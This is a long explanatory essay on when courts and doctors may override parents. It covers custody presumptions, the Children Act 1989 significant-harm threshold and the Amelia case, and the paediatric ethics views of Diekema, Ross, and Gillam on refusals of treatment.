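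A slightly wrong schedule probably isn't a disaster for a child whose routine merely suits one house better, but it may be for a child with a violent parent. Nearly every presumption therefore has an exception for abuse, but the exception only helps a parent who can prove the abuse. If the mother in the example says that the father is violent, and the court wrongly disbelieves her, he gets seven nights under an equal-time rule, four under approximation and perhaps two under *Garska*. The court's mistake therefore harms this child most under equal time. If the violent parent had been the main carer, the order would be reversed, and *Garska* would do the most harm.

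Making an allegation can also backfire. In Duke Law School's symposium, Scott and Emery describe how mothers' groups campaigned to make domestic violence a key factor in custody cases, and fathers' advocates responded by promoting claims of *parental alienation*, in which one parent has turned the child against the other. Each claim seems to give the judge a clear answer, so the two have helped keep the best-interests standard in place. But a child who refuses to see her father may be frightened of him, under pressure from her mother, or both, and the psychologists courts consult often can't tell which.

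Canada is now debating this problem too, although it has no custody presumption. Under its Divorce Act, judges must consider only the child's best interests, with the child's safety and well-being first. The 1985 Act already required them to give a child as much contact with each parent as is consistent with those interests. Amendments in force since 2021 restate this rule in terms of parenting time, but it is not a presumption of equal time. Bill C-223, introduced in September 2025, would direct courts to rely on evidence about abuse and coercive control, and not to assume that violence stops at separation or that a child who resists contact has been coached.

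Eden Hoffer and Kimberley Jackson, writing in Western News in 2026, broadly support the bill because alienation claims can silence parents who report abuse. They also take seriously critics' argument that children resist contact for a mixture of reasons, sometimes including real interference by a parent who has suffered no violence. Limiting what a judge may infer from a child's refusal would protect many abused parents, but it could leave a court unable to help a child in the less typical families where such interference occurs.

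## Harm thresholds for taking children into care, 1975 to today

A custody presumption helps a judge divide a child's time between two parents, but in a child protection case the judge must first decide whether to intervene in the family at all, and a mistake can separate a child from both parents. American reformers in the 1970s wanted statutes to list the serious harms that would justify removing a child. In 1989, by contrast, Parliament replaced a set of fairly precise grounds in England and Wales with one general test, "significant harm".

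### American lists of serious harms

American neglect laws were often very vague. An Iowa statute of the 1960s covered any child whose "unfit surroundings" brought her, in the court's opinion, within the spirit of the law. By the mid-1970s juvenile courts were hearing about 150,000 neglect cases a year, and as many as half may have ended with the child's removal. Those estimates appear in the IJA-ABA Joint Commission on Juvenile Justice Standards' *Standards Relating to Abuse and Neglect*, a model code that lawyers, judges and social scientists drafted for state legislatures.

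Mnookin wanted the state to intervene less at a time when many people wanted it to intervene more, either to help children out of poverty or because of new publicity about battered children. He would have allowed removal only if a child's health was in immediate and substantial danger and no reasonable measure would protect the child at home.

Michael Wald, a law professor at Stanford, proposed more detailed limits. He wrote about the grounds for intervention in 1975, and about removal, foster care and the ending of parental rights in *State Intervention on Behalf of "Neglected" Children* (Wald, 1976). He cites an opposing view from Foster and Freed, who thought a child should have a legal right to "parental love, affection, discipline and guidance", which a court could enforce only by deciding how much affection was enough.

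Wald was also one of the two main drafters of the model code, which drew on his articles. It dropped the words "abuse" and "neglect" in favour of "endangered child", and allowed a court to intervene on six grounds:

- the parents have seriously injured the child other than by accident, or there is a substantial risk that they soon will;
- the child has suffered serious physical harm, or is at substantial risk of it soon, because of conditions the parents created or their failure to supervise or protect her;
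- the child is suffering serious emotional damage, shown by severe anxiety, depression, withdrawal or aggression, and the parents won't provide treatment;
- a parent or another member of the household has sexually abused the child, or someone else has and the parent should have known but did nothing;
- the child needs medical treatment to prevent serious physical harm, and the parents refuse it;
- the child is committing delinquent acts with the parents' encouragement or approval.

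The list leaves out immoral parents, dull homes and poor schooling. A court could act on a prediction of physical injury, but it could act on emotional damage only after the damage had appeared.

Meeting one of the six grounds was not enough for removal. Suppose a boy is seriously malnourished because his father drinks and forgets meals. The court would ask whether supervision and daily help at home would keep him fed. If so, he would stay, even if a foster family could give him a better childhood. Before removing him, the court would have to find a placement where he would not be endangered. The court also could not remove a child solely because of conditions, such as a freezing flat, that the parents would fix if they could.

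The Joint Commission rejected "best interests" as the test for removal for much the same reasons as Mnookin, whose article it cited. It thought legislators should make the value judgements and leave judges to apply them. It admitted that its rules would sometimes produce a worse result for a particular child, but expected them to protect most children better than discretion did.

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit proposed an even narrower list in *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979). Under their proposal, the state could act if parents had died, disappeared or gone to prison without arranging care, if they had seriously injured the child or repeatedly failed to prevent such injuries, or if they refused lifesaving treatment that offered the child a life worth living. It could also act if parents asked a court to place the child, or if the child had bonded with long-term caretakers. Sexual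 abuse counted only after a criminal court had convicted the parent or acquitted them by reason of insanity. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit left out emotional neglect because they thought nobody could define it precisely enough.

A definite list of grounds can leave an abused child unprotected, as the 1979 rule on sexual abuse shows. Under that rule, a girl whose father has molested her stays at home if prosecutors can't prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The model code required only "clear and convincing" evidence, so a court could have protected her.

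Lists don't remove every vague word, either. The model code's official commentary explained that a "serious" physical injury meant a "significant" one. The code also gave legislatures a choice of two versions of the sexual abuse ground, one of which required proof that the abuse had seriously harmed the child.

Legislatures did not adopt the lists as a whole. The drafters described their system as far different from any state's. By early 1980 the American Bar Association had approved twenty volumes of the wider project but had postponed considering the one containing the lists. A 1980 federal law made foster care funding depend on reasonable efforts to keep families together and on reviews every six months, much as the drafters wanted. But it left the grounds for intervention to the states, and many kept broad definitions of neglect.

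### Section 31 of the Children Act

English law has used a general threshold since the *Children Act 1989* came into force in 1991. Under section 31, a local authority, usually the council, can ask a court for a care order. The order gives the council parental responsibility alongside the parents, but The Transparency Project describes the council as "in the driving seat". A court can't make the order once a child has turned seventeen.

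The judge works through these questions in order:

1. Is the child suffering significant harm, or likely to suffer it?
2. Is the harm, or the likelihood of it, attributable to care below what a reasonable parent would give, or to the child being beyond parental control?
3. If so, what order, if any, would be best for the child?
4. Is that order necessary and proportionate, given the family's right to a life together?

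If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the case ends, even if the child would be much better off elsewhere. The threshold is an intervention principle, which determines whether the court may act. If it is met, the child's welfare guides the judge's choice of order. Disputes over medical treatment normally have no such first stage, though campaigners later tried to introduce one.

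"Harm" means ill-treatment or the impairment of health or development, including emotional development. Parliament later added, as an example, the harm children suffer from seeing or hearing someone else being ill-treated. To decide whether impaired health or development is significant, the court compares the child with "a similar child". Suppose a four-year-old with a hearing impairment speaks like a two-year-old. The court compares her speech with what could reasonably be expected of a child her age with the same impairment, so the delay may not be significant. It may be significant if she speaks less well than that because her parents never take her to the clinic.

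The Act doesn't say which similarities count. A court that compared a poor child only with other poor children might accept as normal a developmental delay that good care would prevent. It could avoid that by comparing her with all children of her age, but might then blame her parents for the effects of poverty.

To assess the parents' care, the judge asks what care a reasonable parent would give this child, so parents who are doing their best can still fall short. Before the Act, the government explained that a finding against parents was not meant as a judgement on their character. If a teenager with sensible parents keeps running away to dangerous company, the court can instead rely on the child being beyond parental control.

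By the time of the trial, a neglected baby may have been thriving with foster carers for a year. In *Re M* (1994), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that courts should assess harm as of the date the council first stepped in, provided its protective arrangements had continued since. Otherwise a council that protected a child promptly would weaken its case for keeping her safe.

Once the threshold is met, the child's welfare becomes paramount. The judge considers a statutory checklist and may make an order only if that would be better for the child than making none. Under amendments to the *Children Act 1989*, the judge must also examine the long-term parts of the council's care plan, but need not review the rest.

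The European Convention on Human Rights also requires intervention to be proportionate. Under the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (a Child)* (2013), adoption against the parents' wishes is allowed only when "nothing else will do". Lady Hale, one of the judges, warned against simply matching the severity of the order to the severity of the harm. She recalled a mother who was slowly starving her baby because she couldn't cope with a feeding tube. The harm was extreme, but with help the baby could stay at home. A less serious harm may justify removal if there is no other way to prevent it.

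The American model code also had two stages, but its second stage was narrower. After finding a child endangered, an American court would decide only how to protect her from that kind of harm with the least interference. An English court considers the whole of her welfare, so it must again weigh goods that have no common measure. Proportionality limits this weighing, because a better home elsewhere is not reason enough for adoption, but it doesn't settle how much weight a judge should give a child's tie to her parents.

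### What the council must prove

Section 31 lets a court act on likely harm, so it doesn't have to wait until a child is injured. In *Re H* (1996), the House of Lords held that "likely" means a real possibility that the court can't sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The harm doesn't have to be more likely than not.

The facts behind the prediction need stronger proof. In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords confirmed that the council must prove them on the ordinary balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation. If the judge decides that an event probably happened, the court treats it as certain; otherwise, the court treats it as though it never happened.

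This can have the odd result that a court must disregard a larger risk but can act on a smaller one. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a man abused his stepdaughter, and that if he did, there is a 50 per cent chance he will abuse her younger sister. The younger girl's risk from this source is 20 per cent, but the court must disregard it because the council hasn't proved the earlier abuse. In another family, there is a 60 per cent chance that the abuse happened, and if it did, only a 20 per cent chance that it will be repeated. The risk is 12 per cent, yet the court can act because it takes the earlier abuse as proved.

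A rule based only on the risk to the child would better protect the younger girl in the first family, but it would also let the state take children from parents who had probably done nothing wrong. The House of Lords preferred to make the state prove the facts it relied on, which is a value judgement about parents as well as children.

The Supreme Court applied the same approach in *In re J (Children)* (2013). An earlier court had found that a parent was one of several people who might have injured another child, but could not say who had. The Supreme Court held that this finding alone could not establish that a child now in the parent's care was likely to suffer harm. Two of the judges, Lords Wilson and Sumption, thought it should carry no weight even alongside other facts.

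Courts also have to combine the likelihood of harm with its gravity. Lady Hale said in a 2001 case that a fairly low risk may justify action if the harm is grave enough, but that the near-certainty of a minor harm might not. A court that multiplied probability by gravity would also need a minimum gravity to rule out slight harms. For example, if it scored gravity from 0 to 100 and acted when the product was at least 5, it would act on a 10 per cent risk of an injury scored at 80, which gives 8. But it would also act on a 95 per cent chance of a harm scored at 8, which gives 7.6. A minimum gravity of, say, 20 would exclude the second case.

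Section 31 gives judges neither the probability of each outcome nor the value to place on it, so they still need the predictions and values that Mnookin thought they lacked under the best-interests standard. These matter a great deal when the harm is moderate and uncertain, but less in easy cases, since almost any plausible probabilities and values would justify protecting a baby whose father has fractured her skull.

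### Tolerating eccentric and barely adequate parents

*Re L* concerned parents with learning difficulties. A psychologist had found no obvious harm to their children, but worried about "subtle and ambiguous consequences" of the parents' deficiencies. A judge nevertheless found the threshold crossed. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2006. Lord Justice Wilson said such consequences could not also be significant harm.

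Mr Justice Hedley reheard the case in 2007 and found that the threshold had not been crossed. He said society must tolerate "the eccentric, the barely adequate and the inconsistent", even though some children will suffer as a result. Significant harm had to involve more than "commonplace human failure or inadequacy". He refused to define the term further because families go wrong in too many ways.

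Under his ruling, judges must disregard a good deal of real disadvantage. An earlier judge, Lord Templeman, had written that public authorities "cannot improve on nature". Lady Hale pointed out that this is factually false, because a council could often improve babies' lives by moving them from poor parents to excellent adopters. She took him to mean that councils have no right to do so.

The ruling gives less help in deciding how bad an uncommon failure must be. In *Re MA* (2009), a couple had ill-treated a child living with them, but their own children were healthy and had strong bonds with them. One or other of the parents had slapped and kicked their eldest daughter and hit her on the head. The trial judge found that she had not suffered significant harm and that the threshold was not crossed. Two appeal judges let his decision stand, while the third, Wilson, thought the evidence didn't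 permit it.

### Amelia's case

The UK Supreme Court (2013) considered a harder case, about a girl the judges called Amelia. She was born prematurely in late April 2010 and went straight from hospital to a foster carer, so her parents never had the chance to harm her at home. Barnet council wanted her adopted because it thought they would harm her emotionally.

Amelia's mother was 15 when her own stepfather began a sexual relationship with her, and he dominated her for more than twenty years. She had convictions for fraud and for making false allegations in her defence. Psychiatrists diagnosed somatisation disorder, in which a person keeps seeking medical help for symptoms that physical illness doesn't explain. One of them, Dr Bass, also diagnosed a mild to moderate factitious disorder, which leads people to exaggerate or invent symptoms. Amelia's father had 52 criminal convictions, but none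 since he left prison in 2009.

The parents visited Amelia for an hour and a half, five days a week, for two years. At trial, Judge Cryan found that they were devoted to her and had "not put a foot wrong". But he thought Amelia might receive unnecessary medical treatment, copy her mother's way of using illness, or grow up confused by her parents' constant lying.

Dr Bass and a psychologist thought the child could not go home safely, but Dr Dale, a social work consultant, and the guardian appointed to speak for her thought she could with support. They all agreed that professionals would have to monitor the family, but Judge Cryan concluded that the parents would never cooperate honestly. The mother had made 23 complaints about professionals and the foster carer in about twenty months, and both parents had lied and abandoned an assessment. The judge found the threshold crossed, though "not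 perhaps in the most extreme way", and called adoption "the only viable option".

The mother's barrister replied that many parents are hypochondriacs, criminals or benefit cheats, that their children often copy them, and that the state doesn't take those children away. Lord Wilson, by now a Supreme Court judge, agreed but thought this missed the point, because Amelia's parents would obstruct anyone who tried to protect her. The council conceded that without this obstruction the court might not have found the likely harm significant.

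That concession makes the reasoning look circular. As Lady Hale noted, parents have no legal duty to cooperate with social services until the threshold is crossed. If the feared harm isn't significant, they may turn social workers away, and their refusal shouldn't make the harm significant. Lord Neuberger answered that parents who block help their child needs are parenting her badly. This is convincing if the child already faces a harm that help would reduce, because blocking the help makes that harm more likely. But it doesn't show that copying a mother's complaints about her health is serious enough to count as significant harm.

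The court dismissed the parents' appeal by four votes to one. All five judges left the finding on the threshold in place, but they disagreed about how far to define "significant" harm. Lord Wilson declined to define the word because he thought lawyers would then argue about the definition. Lady Hale preferred the dictionary's "considerable, noteworthy or important". She rejected an earlier suggestion that harm is significant if it justifies state intervention, because she thought it was circular.

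She also told judges to state exactly what harm they feared, why it was significant, what was wrong with the parents' care and how likely the harm was. These instructions make it harder for a judge to rely on an unexplained feeling, which was one of Mnookin's main complaints about best interests, but they don't supply the missing weights.

### Lady Hale's dissent

Lady Hale had "the gravest doubts" that the feared harm was serious or likely enough to meet the threshold. The mother's older daughter had grown up in the stepfather's house, when her mother's medical problems were at their worst, yet there was no evidence that she had received excessive treatment. The other harms would develop slowly, if at all, and Amelia's school, friends and wider family might protect her. Lady Hale accepted the finding that the threshold was met only because Judge Cryan, unlike her, had spent weeks with the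 witnesses.

She dissented on whether adoption was necessary. She argued that the court had to establish what the parents needed to cooperate with before asking whether they would. The psychiatrists wanted a plan to alert doctors to the mother's history, and the mother had attended her antenatal appointments and seen both psychiatrists. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013), the dissent said that the case rested on a mere possibility of psychological harm and that nobody had shown that nothing except adoption would do.

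Her argument about the medical plan is strong, but even Dr Dale thought the family needed a wider programme of support and monitoring. The majority had good evidence that the parents would deceive the people running it. Whether that justified adoption depends on how much harm Amelia would have suffered without the programme, which Judge Cryan never specified. If a court scored that harm at 30 on the invented scale, a 20 per cent chance of it would give 6 and cross the line, while a 15 per cent chance would give 4.5 and fall short, but no psychiatrist could tell those two risks apart.

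The rules on appeals allow such disagreements to stand. An appeal court can reverse a finding on the threshold, or a care order, if it thinks the trial judge was wrong. Lord Neuberger added that if an appeal judge can't say whether the decision was right or wrong, the appeal fails. Lady Hale and Lord Kerr thought an appeal court should decide for itself whether an adoption plan is proportionate, but the other three outvoted them. On the majority's approach, one judge could have sent Amelia for adoption and another could have sent her home, and an appeal court might have upheld either decision.

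The legal blogger suesspiciousminds (2013), in *Supreme Court and emotional harm*, had hoped the Supreme Court would clarify whether a tenuous risk of future emotional harm could justify adoption. Another legal blogger, obiterj (2013), thought readers might be surprised that judges were still settling the Act's meaning after more than twenty years. Although councils all apply the same test, how often they remove children varies between regions and caseworkers.

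### Amelia under the American lists

Amelia's case would have been clearer under the American proposals. She was not suffering emotional damage, and nobody expected her parents to injure her seriously in the near future, so she met none of the model code's six grounds. She would have gone home under Mnookin's test because she was in no immediate danger, and the 1979 list didn't cover emotional harm. Judges could have agreed on that result even if they disagreed about how much a mother's lying matters.

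Whether it would have been a good result depends largely on whether anyone would have noticed things going wrong. Lady Hale observed that the state can always step in later if a possible harm starts to become real. Waiting is usually safer with slow emotional harm than with a violent parent, because a teacher or doctor may see the signs before the damage is severe. But Amelia's parents had a long record of deceiving professionals, and Judge Cryan didn't believe anyone could monitor the family effectively.

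## The harm principle in paediatric ethics, 1989 to 2004

The judges in Amelia's case had a statute that set how much harm would justify taking her from her parents. When parents refuse treatment, the doctor usually has only the advice to do what is best for the child, which doesn't specify how bad a refusal must be before the doctor should ask the state to step in. From 1989, medical ethicists began to separate the question of what parents should choose from the question of when someone else may overrule them.

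### From best interests to basic needs

Buchanan and Brock's theory, as Quist (2019) describes it in *Pediatric Decision Making*, starts from respect for a patient's self-determination and concern for the patient's well-being. When an adult can no longer decide, a surrogate can often serve both by following wishes the patient expressed earlier. A three-year-old has never had any wishes about chemotherapy, so her surrogate can go only by her well-being. Buchanan and Brock wanted that surrogate to be a parent, guided by the child's best interests.

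Their reasons were much like those Diekema later gave for deferring to parents, starting with the idea that parents know and care most about the child's good. *How should we decide how to treat the child* objects that knowing a child is different from knowing what is best for her. A mother may know that her son panics at needles but not how well a drug works.

In a 1998 book, Lainie Friedman Ross, a paediatrician and philosopher, rejected the best-interests standard even as a guide for parents. Under her model, *constrained parental autonomy*, parents must meet each child's basic needs but may otherwise put the family's interests ahead of what is best for one child. Diekema summarises these needs as the goods, skills, liberties and opportunities a child must have to become an adult who can make and carry out her own plans. Ross bases the constraint on Kant's principle that nobody may treat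 a person merely as a means. She uses the model both to guide parents and to decide when to overrule them.

Donating bone marrow to a sibling is a hard test for this model. Ross lets parents consent on behalf of Ann, a six-year-old whose brother needs her marrow. The parents are using Ann to help him, but Ross thinks they may do so if they also respect her as a developing person. She also thinks Ann benefits indirectly, because Ann depends on her family. Ross would even let parents compel a competent fourteen-year-old to donate after he has refused, because they may shape the person he is becoming. She thinks children should take part in decisions, but that giving them adults' rights would, in words quoted in *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision-making*, "deny them the protection they need".

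In his review of Ross's *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision Making*, signed JDM (2000), the philosopher John Mullen finds it odd to protect a boy's future autonomy by forcing him to be good. He also thinks "basic needs" is too loose. Ross accepts the restrictive way the Amish bring up children, partly for the good of their community. An Amish boy may be healthy and loved but have few of the skills he would need to live anywhere else. Whether his parents have met his basic needs depends on how many kinds of life he must be able to choose from.

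In 2019 Ross argued that because people can't agree on what is best, doctors should accept parental decisions that are good enough. Quist largely supports her but notes that people may also disagree about how to balance the rights of parent, child and family. Her approach has nevertheless attracted support. *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making* reports that 17 experts with diverse views agreed on six recommendations, which Ross says don't hold parents to "a single 'best' judgment".

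### Diekema's case against best interests

Diekema also wanted the state to tolerate second-best choices, but he set the limit at harm. In his 2004 article, he claimed that the best-interests standard gives too little guidance and doesn't describe what courts do.

He accepts that the standard works when a safe, effective treatment would save a child's life. He thinks it is harder to apply when the threat is less serious, as with a cleft lip. It also doesn't determine whose values should prevail when parents and doctors disagree. And doctors tend to reduce a child's interests to medical ones. With leukaemia, for example, they may stress the chance of survival and underrate the suffering the treatment will cause the child.

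The cleft lip is a poor example because, as Brummett (2019) points out in *Whose harm?*, parents who want what is best would have it repaired, whereas a harm threshold requires someone to decide whether leaving it unrepaired is serious enough. Brummett also reports that Diekema later accepted best interests as a standard for advising parents and objected only to using it to overrule them. This position is stronger because his most persuasive examples are about overruling. In one of them, he takes his children along when he drives to fetch his morning coffee. This exposes them to a small risk with no benefit to them, but hardly anyone would say he must stay at home.

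Diekema relies mainly on legal commentary to show what courts do. It suggests that judges usually override parents when a child's life is in danger and treatment would readily help, and otherwise leave parents a good deal of discretion. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman defends the best-interests standard by saying that it doesn't demand what is literally best. Diekema replies that she has adopted a different standard under the old name.

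If Diekema is right about the courts, renaming the standard would change few rulings. It could still affect which cases reach a court because, according to Diekema, people who take "best" literally often call for state intervention that most others would consider inappropriate.

### The eight conditions

Diekema would let the state override parents only if their decision makes serious harm significantly more likely than the other options would. Serious harm includes death, loss of health, disfigurement and intense pain. His example is a boy with cancer whose parents refuse him painkillers because they fear the drugs will kill him. The refusal won't cause his death, but the pain is serious enough to justify intervention.

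A risk of serious harm is only the first of eight conditions, all of which must hold before the state compels treatment:

1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent. If there is time, doctors should keep trying to reach agreement with the parents.
3. The child needs the refused treatment to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy. Experts should agree, ideally on good evidence, that it is very likely to work, which rules out experimental therapies.
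5. The treatment doesn't itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits and burdens is significantly better than that of the parents' choice. The harm of overruling the parents counts against intervening.
6. No option that is less intrusive and more acceptable to the parents would prevent the harm. If the state does intervene, it should do as little as possible, and the child should normally stay at home.
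7. The state would intervene in all similar cases. The parents' reasons don't matter, so a court should treat a fear of contaminated blood just as it treats a religious objection to transfusion.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

Lynn Gillam later adapted these conditions for disagreements on the ward.

### Three refusals

Suppose a girl has newly diagnosed leukaemia. Chemotherapy gives her a 90 per cent chance of survival, and without it she will die. A second girl's leukaemia has returned after treatment, and another, harsher course would give her a 20 per cent chance of survival. A healthy boy lives in a town where nearly everyone has had the measles vaccine, but he has not. In each case, the parents have talked to doctors at length and still refuse the treatment or vaccine. The figures are illustrative.

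| Condition | New leukaemia | Relapse | Measles vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant risk of serious harm | Met: risk of death rises from 10 to 100 per cent | Met: risk of death rises from 80 to 100 per cent | Not met |
| 2. Imminent harm | Met | Met | Not met |
| 3. Treatment necessary | Met | Met | Not met while others' immunity protects him |
| 4. Proven efficacy | Met | Doubtful | Met |
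| 5. Clear net benefit | Met | Not met | Doubtful, since the benefit is tiny |
| 6. No less intrusive option | Met if the parents refuse every effective treatment | Met on the same terms | Not met: doctors can wait |
| 7. Same action in similar cases | Met | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 8. Most parents would agree | Probably met | Probably not met | Probably not met |

The first girl's case depends mainly on condition 5. If that condition ruled out every treatment with a significant risk of serious harm, the state could never order chemotherapy. Diekema's discussion of cancer suggests that he wants to compare the treatment's danger with the danger of going without it. On that reading, the state may order chemotherapy for this girl. Doctors should still offer any equally effective treatment that her parents dislike less, and she should stay in her parents' custody if they don't obstruct treatment.

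Condition 5 is also decisive in the relapse, but there it weighs against intervention. Diekema discusses the similar case of Colin Newmark, a Delaware boy with Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40 per cent chance of survival. In 1991 the Delaware Supreme Court let them refuse because the treatment was itself life-threatening and unlikely to succeed. Diekema thinks the refusal clearly put Colin at risk of serious harm, but that the court could reasonably ask whether treatment would merely replace one serious harm with another.

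A simple calculation shows how a treatment can be best for a child without being one the state should compel. Score survival at 100 and death at 0. Let *s* be the chance of survival with treatment, *b* the burdens of treatment, and *m* the extra margin the state needs before it overrules the parents. The state may compel treatment only if:

100*s* − *b* > *m*

Parents who simply want what is best for their child would accept any treatment with a positive score, which means setting *m* at 0. If *b* is 15 and *m* is 20, the first girl's treatment scores 75, so the state may compel it. The second girl's treatment scores 5, so it is still the better choice for her, but the benefit is too small to justify overruling her parents. Treatment for a boy with a 40 per cent chance would score 25, just enough for the state to intervene. If a judge put the boy's burdens at 25 instead of 15, the score would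 fall to 15 and the judge would leave the decision to his parents.

Diekema's conditions do not specify *b* or *m*, so judges still have to weigh survival against suffering. *Harm is all you need?* (2016), by Giles Birchley, argues that harm is no more determinate than best interests. Diekema had anticipated this objection in 2004, arguing that any threshold needs interpretation and that the main fault of the best-interests standard, whether or not it is subjective, is that it is the wrong test for state intervention.

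The outcome of the vaccine case depends on condition 1. If the boy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching measles this year, and 1 in 100 infected children suffers serious harm, his risk of serious harm is 1 in a million. In an outbreak that gave him a 1 in 5 chance of infection, that risk would be 1 in 500. Diekema doesn't say what number counts as significant, but he thinks an epidemic could justify vaccinating a child against the parents' wishes unless something less intrusive, such as quarantine, would protect the child.

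He also considers a child with a deep, dirty wound and no immunity to tetanus. The state may compel a tetanus vaccine but can't add a chickenpox vaccine at the same visit. Brummett reports that Diekema returned to this example in 2011. Doctors believe that vaccination is in the child's best interests both before and after the injury, but many would seek state intervention only after it, because serious harm is likely only then.

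Ross's model might lead to a different conclusion about the healthy boy. *Best Interest, Basic Interest, and Parental Autonomy in Child Vaccination Choices* discusses Roland Pierik and Marcel Verweij's list of basic interests, which includes protection against lethal and disabling diseases. If that protection is a basic need, the boy's parents may be failing to meet it even though his neighbours' immunity keeps his present risk low.

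### Does Mill support a threshold of serious harm?

Diekema bases his threshold on Mill's harm principle. Taylor (2023) replies in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle* that the principle doesn't specify how serious the harm must be. Diekema also cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that preventing harm is always a good reason for a criminal law. But there may be other good reasons, so Feinberg's principle doesn't show that the state must tolerate lesser harms.

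On Taylor's reading, harm to others brings an action within society's jurisdiction, and a further test determines whether society may intervene. Under that test, the state may intervene when the harm comes from breaching a duty to a particular person. Mill wrote that society may exact a duty "as one exacts a debt", though it may have prudential reasons not to. He had little sympathy for parents who claimed a private domain, and complained that people treated a man's children as if they were "literally, rather than metaphorically, a part of himself".

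Taylor thinks parents owe their children much more than protection from disaster, including preventive care and treatment when there is good reason to think it safe and effective. The parents of the newly diagnosed girl therefore breach a duty. So, probably, do the parents who refuse the measles vaccine, even if their son is unlikely to catch measles. The relapse case is less clear, because parents may not owe a child a harsh treatment that usually fails. Someone would have to decide what parents owe, much as an English court applying section 31 must decide what care a reasonable parent would give. But section 31 also requires significant harm, so it combines Diekema's concern with Taylor's.

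Taylor also argues that a single counterexample would refute the claim that only serious harm justifies intervention, and suggests laws against smacking and laws requiring vaccination as counterexamples. Diekema has a good answer on vaccination because he recognises a separate state power to protect other people's health. He could add that his conditions apply to forcing treatment on a child, whereas Taylor counts regulations and even help for parents as intervention. A ban on smacking may need less justification than a court order for chemotherapy.

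Taylor seems right that one sentence from *On Liberty* can't support the whole threshold, but Diekema could drop the appeal to Mill and keep the eight conditions. Overruling parents can frighten a child and damage a family, and officials make mistakes. Those risks, together with parents' own claim to raise their children, are a reason to wait for serious harm before using force. There is much less reason to wait if a nurse's visit or free transport to a clinic would solve the problem.

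### Religious refusals

Diekema considers it easy to justify a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness's child, or insulin for a Christian Scientist's, because the child may die without treatment and the treatment is safe and proven. Brummett agrees that the state should intervene but denies that Diekema's eight conditions establish this. He imagines a society in which 95 per cent of people are Jehovah's Witnesses and a parent asks for a transfusion for their child. Officials who believe that blood would deprive the child of eternal salvation see a serious and imminent harm, and most parents agree. The officials therefore forbid the transfusion by following the same conditions.

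Diekema criticised best-interests decisions for ignoring parents' beliefs about salvation, but his own verdict counts only the child's death. Brummett wants ethicists to state the few metaphysical claims they rely on, such as that a transfusion doesn't bar anyone from salvation. He thinks any moral standard needs such claims in these disputes, so his objection is no reason to return to the best-interests standard.

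Diekema could answer that condition 4 requires sound evidence. Doctors can show that transfusions prevent death from severe blood loss, but the officials in Brummett's society can't show that refusing them saves souls. The officials might reply that scripture is evidence. Diekema would then have to say that the state should rely only on evidence that people can check without sharing a faith. That commitment is fairly modest, but it isn't neutral between the two societies. He would also need to change condition 8, because a majority of parents can be wrong about what harms a child.

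Another possible reply uses an idea Diekema takes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, that decisions for children should preserve goods they would want whatever life they later choose. A child has to survive to choose any life, including life as a Jehovah's Witness. Brummett mentions a seventeen-year-old in Pennsylvania who refused blood for severe anaemia, as did her parents, and received it under a court order. Four years later she told medical students that she could no longer hope for eternal paradise and would rather have "died pure". The transfusion gave her those years and the chance to speak for herself, but she thought she had lost something more important because of it, and appealing to her future choices could not change her mind.

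## The zone of parental discretion, 2010 onwards

Diekema's conditions are for deciding when the state may compel treatment, but most disagreements between doctors and parents never reach a court. At the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, staff can take them to the Children's Bioethics Centre, which opened in 2005. According to the University of Melbourne, the centre had advised on more than 180 cases by 2022. In about 22 per cent of them, parents disagreed with the doctors' recommendation.

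In the Pediatric Ethics Podcast's *Zone of Parental Discretion*, Lynn Gillam, the centre's academic director, describes its early meetings. The group usually began by asking what was best for the child. It often made no progress, because the outcome was uncertain or because parents and doctors valued different things. People found it much easier to agree on whether the parents' choice would harm the child.

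In 2010, Gillam wrote about the *zone of parental discretion*, the range of parents' choices that may be less than best for a child but are not harmful enough to override. In *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* (2016), Gillam, McDougall and Delany developed it into a tool for clinicians. They also apply it when parents ask for treatment that doctors don't recommend, a situation Diekema's conditions don't cover.

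### The five questions

Clinicians who use the tool work through these questions in order:

1. What do the parents want?
2. What would their choice do to the child?
3. Would that probably be a significant harm?
4. What would resisting or overriding the parents do to the child?
5. Would that harm the child more than the parents' choice would?

The answer to the first question isn't always obvious, and clinicians should clear up any misunderstandings before going on. But they set the parents' reasons aside, as Diekema does. In a 2018 talk, *Navigating the Zone of Parental Discretion*, the Canadian hospital ethicist Stewart says that only the choice's effect on the child matters. Other ethicists disagree. Bioethics Today's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* describes an article in which Moore and Caruso Brown argue that parents' reasons can reveal whether a choice really aims at the child's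 good, and can expose biases in parents and clinicians alike. Their article drew 17 published commentaries, some of which rejected it outright.

For the second question, clinicians consider the child's life as a whole. Stewart's list of a child's interests includes freedom from pain, a long life, play, school, living at home and close relationships.

The third question sets the threshold. Gillam follows Feinberg in treating harm as a setback to a person's interests, and she requires the setback to be significant and reasonably probable.

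### The harm of overriding

Diekema also counted the harm of overruling parents, but only as part of one of his eight conditions. Gillam asks clinicians to consider it separately, in her fourth question. She includes the harm of unsuccessful attempts, since a hospital that loses in court may still have put the family through months of conflict.

Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Decision‐making at the borderline of viability*, discuss a consultant who would have overruled parents if they had refused intensive care for a baby born at 24 weeks. Without intensive care, the baby would almost certainly die soon, but with little suffering. About 53 per cent of babies given intensive care at this gestation in Australia survive without severe disability, after many painful procedures.

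Gillam insists on comparing the options that are actually available: palliative care with the parents "on-board", and intensive care with parents who are not. Angry or distressed parents may hardly come to the bedside. If the baby survives with a disability, he will depend on them for years. If they won't take him home, he may pass through several short foster placements and lose touch with his siblings. She asks whether clinicians are "sure enough" that the parents' decision is "bad enough" for the child, and concludes that in this case they are not.

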